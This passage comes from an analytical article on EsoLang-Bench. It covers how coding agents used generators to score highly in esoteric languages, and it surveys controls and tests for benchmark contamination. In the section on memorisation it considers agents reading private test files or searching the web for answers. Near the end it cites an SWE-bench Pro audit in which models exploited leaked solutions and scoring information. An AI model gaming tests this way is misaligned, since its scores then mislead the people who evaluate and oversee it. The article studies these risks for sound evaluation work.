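The first two spaces mean "push", the third marks the number as positive, the next seven characters are 72 in binary, and L ends the number. This sequence is easy for a program to produce but awkward for a model that has to output blank characters directly. Whitespace also has commands for reading and printing whole numbers, so an agent with an assembler doesn't have to write the extra code that makes Brainfuck programs so long. This may be why even Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of the Whitespace problems.

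### What happened without generators

To test whether metaprogramming caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues made the two best agents write the target language directly. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Scores also dropped sharply in Befunge-98.

The ban removed both generators and the shell, the tool an agent uses to run commands on the computer. An agent can use a shell to test a program on many inputs at once or to examine its output, so losing it may account for part of the drop.

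Even the reduced scores are much higher than the earlier ones, which came entirely from the 20 Easy problems. Without a generator, Opus must have solved at least seven harder problems, and GPT-5.4 xhigh at least nine.

The evidence on Whitespace is contradictory. On the project's website, Sharma and colleagues say the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, which the agents "already solve without building a generator". But the paper describes Opus's Whitespace assembler and says Whitespace programs have to come from a generator because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt the spaces. If the website is right, the agents could write valid Whitespace directly, and the earlier zero was due more to how models had to present their answers than to how well they knew the language.

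The generator didn't have to be in Python. Opus solved 64 Brainfuck problems with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 79, 77 and 79. Opus's lower result with Rust could be due to chance.

### Advice, helper code and more attempts

Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker agents. One version of the prompt contained only written advice, such as generating the code from Python, storing numbers as decimal digits and testing unusual inputs. Another added a small library of helper code taken from the stronger agents' sessions, but no solutions to any of the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

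| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice barely helped, but the library made a large difference to Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these agents could follow the idea of a generator but couldn't build the code it needs. Haiku couldn't use the code even when it was provided.

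That conclusion fits Brainfuck better than Befunge-98. The Brainfuck library contained routines for allocating cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers. According to the paper's list of files, the Befunge-98 library contained only a simulator for running programs, although every agent already had an interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini still went from 15 solved problems to 64. Perhaps a simulator written in Python was easier for the model to use inside its own test scripts, but the experiment doesn't show why the simulator helped.

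Five results in the study are exactly 64: three in this table, and Opus's scores in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. This may be a coincidence, or several agents may have failed the same 16 problems. The records for individual problems would show which.

More local test runs helped only some of the agents. Sharma and colleagues allowed 3, 5, 15, 30 or unlimited runs per problem. Opus improved in both languages as the limit rose, while Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku solved about four problems at every limit. Using more tokens didn't explain the differences between agents either, since Opus solved all 20 Easy problems in Befunge-98 with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet used.

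### What the scores do to the scarcity argument

The best scores rose steeply in all four languages, not only in Whitespace, so the languages' rarity alone can't explain the earlier, lower scores. At most, rarity made the languages hard for models that had to write them directly, without tools.

The gap between Python and Brainfuck scores, used in premise 4 as a measure of generalisation, also depends heavily on the test conditions. Sharma and Chopra list GPT-5.4 xhigh at 100% in Python and 6.2% in Brainfuck, a gap of about 94 points. In the June study, the Brainfuck score is only about one point below that same Python score. Even if the model in the May table was really an older one, such a large change is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit set by training data.

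The agents also did not do best in the more common languages. Sharma and colleagues counted files by their endings in a public code collection, whereas the May version used tag counts. The collection had roughly 100,000 Python files for every Brainfuck file, about a million for every Befunge-98 or Whitespace file, and 10 million for every Shakespeare file. File endings are unreliable for these languages, but Brainfuck was the most common of the four by both measures. It was also the hardest for the agents, who solved 35% of its problems on average, compared with 48% in Befunge-98 and Shakespeare and 84% in Whitespace.

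Scarce training data may still have made it harder to write programs directly, since even GPT-5.4 xhigh solved only 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems without generators. But that result could also reflect how laborious Brainfuck is to write.

With the helper library, a few files of general-purpose routines, Sonnet solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12, so a small amount of code may be enough to overcome scarcity. A model might gain something similar by training on such code, although reading a library in the workspace is much easier than remembering one from training. A count of Brainfuck repositories would hardly reflect such a library, because GitHub would label it as Python.

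The agents used Python to produce code in the rare language, so the benchmark partly tests mainstream programming. An agent needs to design a Python module, test it, find its faults and reuse the parts that work. Developers train models heavily for these skills.

The agents' ranking fits this interpretation. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks in areas such as software engineering and system administration. The six agents rank in almost the same order on Terminal-Bench as they do by average score in the four esoteric languages. Only Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini swap places, as do Haiku and Kimi, for a rank correlation of 0.89. But the esoteric languages spread the agents out more, with 88.4 points between best and worst, compared with 33.3 on Terminal-Bench and 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

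None of this counts against the June study's own claim, which is about using tools to adapt to unfamiliar languages. A good programmer who had to write Brainfuck would probably also write a program to generate it. But the agents' use of generators does weaken premise 2. Although developers have no commercial reason to train on Brainfuck, they have a strong one to train agents to write and debug Python, and that training can also raise the Brainfuck score.

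### Whether memorisation could explain the scores

High scores raise the question of contamination, which the earlier results did not. The best evidence against memorised solutions comes from the ban on generators. If GPT-5.4 xhigh had memorised Brainfuck solutions to most of the problems, it could have written them out without a generator or a shell. But it solved 50 fewer problems under the ban, and Opus solved 37 fewer. Memorised Brainfuck programs therefore can't account for most of either score, though they could account for some of the 29 and 27 problems the models still solved.

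The agents also appear to have worked out their solutions in the sessions rather than recalled them. They found faults in their generators, corrected them and tried again. Sonnet's improvement with the helper library is further evidence, because a model that already knew the answers wouldn't have needed it.

Release dates rule out another route for the strongest agents. Sharma and Chopra posted the first version of their paper on 10 March 2026. By then, all of these models were already available:

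- Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January
- Claude Opus 4.6, released in February
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February
- GPT-5.4, released on 5 March

These models were all released before the benchmark was published in March, so none of them trained on the published version. GPT-5.4 was released only five days before the benchmark, but developers normally finish collecting training data well before a release.

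The dates alone don't exclude two possibilities, though both seem unlikely. The benchmark could have been uploaded earlier, in time for developers to collect it, since it also appears in the programme of the ICLR 2026 conference and Sharma and Chopra's listing gives no submission date. A company could also have updated a model without changing its name. The argument doesn't cover GPT-5.4 mini, because the June study gives only its year of release, but its scores without the library were too low in most languages to need much explaining.

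The dates also don't rule out training on older material. Brainfuck programs for standard exercises had been public for years, and so had tools such as ELVM that generate Brainfuck from other languages. A model trained on the source code of such tools could know how to build a generator without having memorised any solutions. This might be why Opus and GPT-5.4 xhigh designed such similar generators, although programmers facing the same problem would probably arrive at a similar design anyway. The models may also have been trained on synthetic data in esoteric languages, which outsiders can't check when the models are closed.

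Sharma and colleagues accept that they can't rule out previous exposure, and they claim only that the languages are rare compared with mainstream ones. They compared 20 of the problem descriptions with public Brainfuck code and found that the two shared mostly generic fragments. But the descriptions are in English, so they would share little text with Brainfuck programs even if the solutions were public. A better check would be to run public programs on the benchmark's tests.

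An agent with internet access could also, in principle, have looked up the answers during its session. Sharma and colleagues call the six tests private, but they loaded them from the public dataset, which was already online when the agents ran. The rules for the advice experiment, which they describe as the default, forbid web searches. However, the main Brainfuck prompt, which they print in full, doesn't mention web searches, and they don't describe any technical block on network access.

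Agents may also have been able to read the tests on their own computer. The main prompt includes an instruction not to read the private test files. According to one part of the paper, the set-up blocked access to neighbouring folders, but according to another, agents only had instructions not to look there.

The published transcripts show no sign that an agent looked up answers, and an agent that had done so would not have needed to work on generators. But the ban on generators can't rule out such cheating, because removing the shell would also have made it harder to reach the test files or the web. Sharma and colleagues logged the agents' shell commands, so searching those logs for web requests and reads of the test files would largely settle whether any agent looked up answers.

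The problems themselves were almost certainly familiar to the agents. A generator makes this familiarity more useful, because an agent that has learned how to compute Fibonacci numbers only has to write the method with its own helper functions.

### Where the scores stand

Newer agents have almost no room to improve in four of the five languages. GPT-5.4 xhigh left one Brainfuck problem unsolved in the main June session, so the public problems can no longer distinguish the best agents from one another, though they can still distinguish smaller or cheaper ones. Agents have more room to improve in Unlambda, which the June study left out.

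High scores from newer models will also be harder to interpret. Any model whose training data extends past March 2026 may have trained on the problems and their tests. If the data extends past June, it may also include the metaprogramming study, which describes the strategy in detail and prints parts of the generators for E04 in Python, JavaScript and Rust.

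## Controls that do not depend on rarity alone

Newer models may have trained on EsoLang-Bench itself, so the rarity of its languages is no longer enough to interpret a high score. Designers can make prior exposure less useful by changing the language or the problems, or by limiting who can see the problems. Testers can also leave the benchmark unchanged and look for evidence that a particular model has trained on it.

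### Languages newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a language that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date its developer stopped collecting data. Using such a language rules out both language exposure and solution exposure without counting repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues chose Gleam and MoonBit partly for this reason, and the models they tested solved almost none of the hard problems in either language.

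Release dates can mislead because programmers had already published hundreds of Gleam repositories before version 1.0. Alibaba has given no official cutoff for the Qwen 3 models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models trained on Gleam or MoonBit. A benchmark designer could partly avoid this problem by testing only a language's newest features, such as the "virtual packages" that MoonBit introduced on 16 May 2025.

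*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tests models in Cangjie, a language that Huawei introduced in 2024. The paper's agent learns the language while it works by exploring the documentation and checking its own code. The agent did significantly better than fine-tuned models and models that only retrieved relevant passages. The experiment covers one well-documented language, so the method may work less well where documentation is poor.

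Unlike Brainfuck, new practical languages have makers who want AI systems to write code in them, which weakens these languages as controls. Huawei has good reason to publish Cangjie code and tutorials, and AI developers may train on them deliberately. The protection that newness gives against contamination also expires, as it did for Kalamang.

### Obscure languages with familiar relatives

*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested models in four esoteric languages: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. Given documentation and a few examples, the models wrote some correct programs, but they did far worse than similar models do in common languages.

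The team then had models generate solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. This produced the improvement described earlier on the EsoEval test problems in Pyth. Some of that gain may come from close similarity between the examples and the test, because the Pyth examples were solutions to EsoEval problems. In Minipy, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 51% to 65%.

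Minipy and Pyth are weak controls because they borrow heavily from Python, so a model that has memorized a Python solution may only have to abbreviate it. Sharma and Chopra describe all four languages as derived from Python and contrast them with their own five. That is wrong for at least 0815, whose programs are strings of symbols and hexadecimal numbers. Like Brainfuck, all four existed before the test, so the argument about exposure still depends on their rarity.

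### Familiar languages with altered rules

A designer can change the rules of a familiar language instead of finding an unfamiliar one. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a small version of C in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and asked for the final values of the variables.

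One version swapped the meanings of common operators, so plus meant minus, "less than" meant "greater than", and `7 + 2` gave 5. Another kept the meanings but replaced the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely encountered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 162 short programs adapted from public coding problems.

| Model | Normal C, no rules given | Normal C, with rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
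|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

The models hardly needed the rules for ordinary C, because they already knew the language. Most of them did much worse with swapped meanings than with new symbols, which suggests that habits from ordinary C interfered. A low score in a swapped language may therefore understate how well a model could learn a language completely new to it.

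New symbols lowered the strongest models' scores by only about five points. A model can translate each symbol back into ordinary C, so changing the symbols gives little protection by itself. The effect was larger on randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. On those, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with normal C, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped meanings. The new symbols also doubled the programs' median length in tokens, which may explain part of the drop.

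The notation in which the rules are written also matters. With swapped meanings, QwQ scored 71% in one formal notation and 7% in another, even though most models could match individual rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly in both. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, and current ones may not make the same mistakes.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses the same two changes in a task where models predict how a program ends. If multiplication and division swap meanings, for example, `5 * 0` becomes a division by zero and stops the program. This makes it easy to detect a model that still applies the usual rules.

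Researchers could alter Brainfuck in the same way. Suppose that `+` becomes `>`, `>` becomes `-`, `-` becomes `<` and `<` becomes `+`. The program that prints the letter A would change from the first line below to the second:

```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
>>>>>>>>[->>>>>>>>+<]->.
```

A model that recited the original program would fail, because in the altered language that program would begin by moving the pointer left eight times. Writing a program takes exactly as much work in the altered language as in Brainfuck, so a much lower score would suggest that the model had relied on previous exposure to Brainfuck. It could also mean that knowledge of the original language had interfered, as happened with C.

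Replacing Brainfuck's characters with different ones would work as a control only for models without tools. A coding agent could write ordinary Brainfuck and convert it with one line of Python. To challenge an agent, a designer would have to change how the language works, which in practice means inventing a new one.

### The experiment that EsoLang-Bench lacks

An invented language rules out language exposure and solution exposure completely until someone publishes it. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, researchers would also have to vary how much of the language a model trains on. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge the need for such an experiment but don't describe its design, which could work like this:

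1. Researchers invent four languages as awkward as Brainfuck and four as easy as Python. Within each group, the languages need similar numbers of commands and programs of similar length. People who learn them from the documentation should also find them equally hard.
2. A compiler turns ordinary programs into each language. The researchers remove every program that solves a test problem.
3. They train several copies of one model on the same ordinary text and add a different amount of code in each invented language. Other text makes up the difference, so that every copy trains on the same total.
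4. They test every copy on new problems in all eight languages and in Python, with and without the documentation.

Each language should appear at every level of exposure, in case one turns out to be easier than intended. For the four awkward languages, this takes only four copies of the model:

| Copy of the model | Language A | Language B | Language C | Language D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 100 million |
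| 2 | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 100 million | None |
| 3 | 10 million | 100 million | None | 1 million tokens |
| 4 | 100 million | None | 1 million tokens | 10 million |

The easy languages would follow the same pattern in the same four copies. A fifth copy with no invented code would show whether learning one language helps with the others.

If more training raised scores in the awkward languages almost to the Python level, scarce training data would be the main cause of the low scores. If scores levelled off far below those in the easy languages, the main cause would be the difficulty of the languages themselves. Both probably contribute, and the experiment would measure how much each does at each level of exposure.

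The researchers could measure memorisation in the same training runs by putting solutions to a random half of the test problems in the training data, with a known number of copies of each. The main weakness is that results from a small model, which a university could afford to train, might not apply to leading models. A small model may fail in a difficult language however much code it trains on.

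### Disguised problems

The best-developed disguise comes from linguistics puzzles. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver works out the grammar from them and translates new ones.

A model that already knows the language can skip the reasoning. To prevent this, the team removed the names of the languages and replaced letters throughout each problem, producing up to six disguised versions of it.

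Random replacement would ruin many of the puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the vowel before it. The solver has to notice which vowels go together, so a replacement must preserve those pairings. Experts wrote separate replacement rules for every problem, and two medallists from the international competition checked a sample and found that its puzzles could still be solved by the same steps.

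The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and at most 0.48 on the disguised ones, where 1 is a perfect score. The drop was especially large for widely spoken languages such as Finnish and Japanese, for which it averaged 0.59.

Memorised answers don't seem to be the main reason for the drop. Khouja and colleagues tested some of the models on five problems from the 2025 competition that were not yet online, and disguising them lowered scores by a similar amount. In the terms used for code, the disguise mostly removed the benefit of language exposure rather than solution exposure.

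Some of the drop is unrelated to prior exposure, because strange spelling makes a puzzle harder for anyone. The team gave 172 people either the original or a disguised version of six of the easier problems. People given the disguised version scored 5.7 points lower. On the same problems, the disguise lowered models' scores by 8.6 points on average, but reasoning models' scores fell by only 5.8. This comparison gives no sign that knowing the language helped reasoning models on these easier problems. Nobody has run the human comparison on the harder problems, so the full 11-point gap is an upper estimate of what knowledge contributed for the best models.

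Anyone who disguised EsoLang-Bench's problems or languages would need a similar human comparison, or the extra difficulty would look like evidence of contamination.

Researchers can also change the story around a coding problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes DyCodeEval, a system in which several AI agents rewrite a problem's setting but keep its logic. M08, the Fibonacci problem, might become a question about pairs of rabbits. This could defeat a model that relies on recognising the exact wording, but one that can compute Fibonacci numbers would probably still recognise the underlying problem.

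### Generated and recent problems

A program can generate new problems for every test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) uses 44 tasks with 117 variations, from simple arithmetic to puzzles that take far longer to solve as they grow. Each task can produce more than 10^15 different problems, and a program computes the correct answers.

With so many possibilities, accidental repetition is extremely unlikely. If a developer trained on a billion problems from one task, and the generator picked evenly among them all, the chance that a given test problem was in the training data would be

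```
10^9 ÷ 10^15 = 1 in 1,000,000
```

This rules out memorised answers to particular problems, but it does not protect against targeted training. The generator is a free software package, so a developer can produce as many practice problems as it wants. A model trained on them may learn the 44 tasks very well without getting better at reasoning in general.

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest tasks. The scores also depend on whether the models may use tools. Without them, overall accuracy was 16.8 points lower for GPT-5 and 44 points lower for GPT-5-nano. As with the June agents in Brainfuck, a tester needs to decide whether writing a program to get the answer counts as the ability under test.

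New inputs don't help much when the answer is itself a program, so code benchmarks need new tasks. LiveCodeBench takes dated problems from three programming contest sites. It covers only Python, but *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) extends it to several other languages. Extending LiveCodeBench to Brainfuck or an invented language would reduce both problem exposure and solution exposure.

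Date limits need regular updates. EffiBench-X, a test of how efficiently programs run, keeps only problems released after October 2023, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). That limit was sensible for models trained before then, but it does not prevent contamination in a model trained in 2026.

### Hidden solutions

Another approach is to publish the problems and hide the answers. *CodeGolf Bench* (Padwal, 2025) uses code.golf, a website where people compete to write the shortest program for each task. The site had 115 problems and supported 60 languages at the time. It keeps submissions private unless users choose to publish them.

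A program's score depends on how short it is compared with human competitors' programs, and a program that fails any test gets zero. Scoring by length makes memorisation less helpful, since an ordinary solution copied from a textbook might pass the tests but would rank low. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an average percentile of 71 across two languages when only its best solution to each problem was counted.

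Those two languages were Python and C++, so Padwal's study provides no evidence about how models would do in rare ones. Its design would suit rare languages well, however, because the site's live rankings supply the human comparison that EsoLang-Bench lacks. The people in the rankings are enthusiasts who chose to enter, so they would set a high standard.

Even if one site hides solutions, competitors can post their programs elsewhere, such as on GitHub, and many of the tasks are standard exercises with widely available solutions. The control therefore reduces a model's exposure only to the shortest programs, and the model may still have seen the problems and ordinary solutions to them.

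### Private sets and the November refresh

A private set also hides the problems, but it needs regular replacement to stay useful, because each test run sends the problems to the company that hosts the model. Snorkel AI replaces some of the tasks in *Knowledge Work*, its benchmark of office tasks, about every six months. It moves private tasks into the public set, retires old public ones, and uses only tasks that are still private for the official leaderboard.

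Sharma and Chopra planned a similar control for EsoLang-Bench, with refreshes scheduled from 1 November 2026. At each refresh, they will add at least 40 private problems and rerun every listed model on the public and private problems together. Only the evaluators may see the private problems, under an agreement not to share them.

It is unclear whether the November refresh took place. No announcement seems to have appeared by 5 December, although new results could have been added to the project's leaderboard or repository without one. A delay would not be surprising, because the authors plan to write the new problems after the refresh date, and 40 problems in five languages would need 200 reference solutions. The paper is also inconsistent about the leaderboard. The authors promise an official one in an appendix, but in the checklist at the end they decline to publish one because it could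 encourage gaming.

If the refresh goes ahead, the most useful result will be the difference between a model's public and private scores. The plan is to publish only the combined score, but outsiders could work out the rest by running the 80 public problems themselves. Suppose that a model solves 76 of them in Brainfuck and the leaderboard gives it 100 out of 120:

```
private problems solved = 100 − 76 = 24 of 40 = 60%
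public problems solved  = 76 of 80 = 95%
```

A gap of 35 points would be strong evidence that the model had benefited from exposure to the public problems, provided the private ones were equally hard. With so few problems, a gap of less than about 16 points could easily be chance. Testers could compare the difficulty of the two sets by running GPT-5.4, which came out before either. If it also did worse on the private problems, those problems would be harder.

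Secrecy can also fail if the test itself exposes the answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an audit of SWE-bench Pro in which models exploited leaked solutions and hidden information about the scoring. Their scores were "substantially worse" once the auditors removed both.

### Checking a closed model for exposure

When a developer doesn't publish its training data, testers can look in the model's output for signs that it was trained on the benchmark. Every method of doing this misses some cases and raises some false alarms.

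The simplest control is to withhold the documentation. A model that writes working Unlambda without any instructions must have learned the language in training. Khouja and colleagues ran an equivalent test by removing the clues needed to solve their puzzles, and GPT-4o still got 8% of the original answers right. For example, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh as *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*.

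The disguised puzzles give an estimate of the false-alarm rate, because a model without clues can only guess at them. In this experiment, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B got 2% to 3% right overall. They got about 1% right when the answer was hard to guess, 8% to 11% when it was a single digit, and 31% to 49% when it was yes or no. A program that must pass six tests is very hard to guess, so false alarms should be rare on EsoLang-Bench.

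Missed cases are a bigger problem, because a model may know some of a language and still fail every task. Short questions, such as what a three-command program does, would detect knowledge too slight for the model to complete a whole programming task.

Testers can check whether a model has been exposed to a solution by asking it to reproduce a known program from memory. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that when OpenAI ran this kind of test on SWE-bench Verified, every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The method works best on programs with arbitrary details that nobody would reinvent, such as an unusual arrangement of memory cells. Testers can estimate the false-alarm rate by also asking for programs published after the model's training cutoff.

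A model's failure to recite a test item is weak evidence against contamination, since the model may need a different prompt or may have learned from a reworded version. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as contamination, and training on these would not necessarily lead a model to recite the original.

Testers can also show a model a program and ask which language it is in, a task that Wang and colleagues included in their study. A correct answer shows that the model has trained on something about the language, but one encyclopedia article might be enough. It is almost no evidence of whether the model can write the language. Some languages are easy to recognise from a description alone, since only one language in EsoLang-Bench looks like a blank page and only one looks like a play. No error rates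 seem to be available for this use of the task.

Statistical tests look at probabilities instead of answers. Sharma and colleagues mention one by Oren and colleagues, which relies on the order of the items in a benchmark's published file. A model that has trained on the file may find that order more probable than others. The tester shuffles the items many times and calculates

```
p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order)
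    ÷ (1 + total number of shuffles)
```

If no order is more natural than another, a model that has not trained on the file would rank the published order above 99 shuffles only one time in 100, so the tester can set the false-alarm rate in advance. EsoLang-Bench does not meet this condition because its problems run from Easy to Extra-Hard, and a model might rank that order first without having trained on the file. Shuffling only within each level would reduce this bias.

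How often the test misses contamination depends on the model, the size of the benchmark and the number of copies in the training data. EsoLang-Bench has only 80 problems, which makes contamination harder to detect. The test also fails if a developer shuffled the items before training. It requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which companies with closed models often don't provide.

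### What open training data make possible

Researchers can measure how often contamination tests go wrong by using models with open training data. For each program, they can run a test on the model and search the training data to see whether the result is correct. The *Hubble* models are especially suitable because Wei and colleagues inserted texts into the training data a known number of times.

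Suppose that a recitation test flags 60% of the programs that were in the training data and 2% of those that weren't. If 5% of the programs in a new study had been in the data, the share of flagged programs that were real cases would be

```
(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 61%
```

Even a test with few false alarms would be wrong about two in five of the programs it flags when contamination is rare. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a tester needs both error rates. Error rates measured on a small open model may also be too low or too high for a large closed one.

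Open data also allow a direct experiment on Brainfuck. Researchers could train one model on a full collection and another on the same collection with every Brainfuck program and tutorial removed, then compare the models' scores. This would measure the effect of exposure to the language without assumptions about repository counts.

### The controls compared

The table lists the kind of exposure that each control limits, or helps to detect, and its main gaps.

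| Control | Exposure it limits or detects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Language newer than the cutoff | Limits language and solution exposure until the next round of training | Problem exposure; training encouraged by the language's makers |
| Invented language | Limits language and solution exposure until publication | Problem exposure; general training in learning new languages |
| Familiar language with altered rules | Limits solution exposure; helps detect language exposure | Interference from old habits; agents that translate automatically |
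| Disguised problems | Limits memorised answers and, in linguistics puzzles, language exposure | Familiar methods; extra difficulty from the disguise |
| Generated problems | Limits exposure to exact problems and answers | Targeted training with the same generator |
| Recent, dated problems | Limits problem and solution exposure until the next round of training | Language exposure; familiar methods |
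| Hidden solutions | Limits solution exposure | Problem exposure; solutions on other sites |
| Private rotating set | Limits problem and solution exposure | Targeted training on similar tasks; leaks during testing |
| Withholding the documentation | Detects language exposure | Knowledge too slight to solve a whole problem |
| Asking for known programs | Detects solution exposure | Reworded copies; memories that the prompt doesn't trigger |
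| Language identification | Detects some language exposure | How much the model trained on, and whether it can write the language |
| Test of item order | Detects training on the published file | Shuffled copies; models that don't reveal probabilities |
| Searching open training data | Detects language, problem and solution exposure | Closed models; reworded copies that the search misses |
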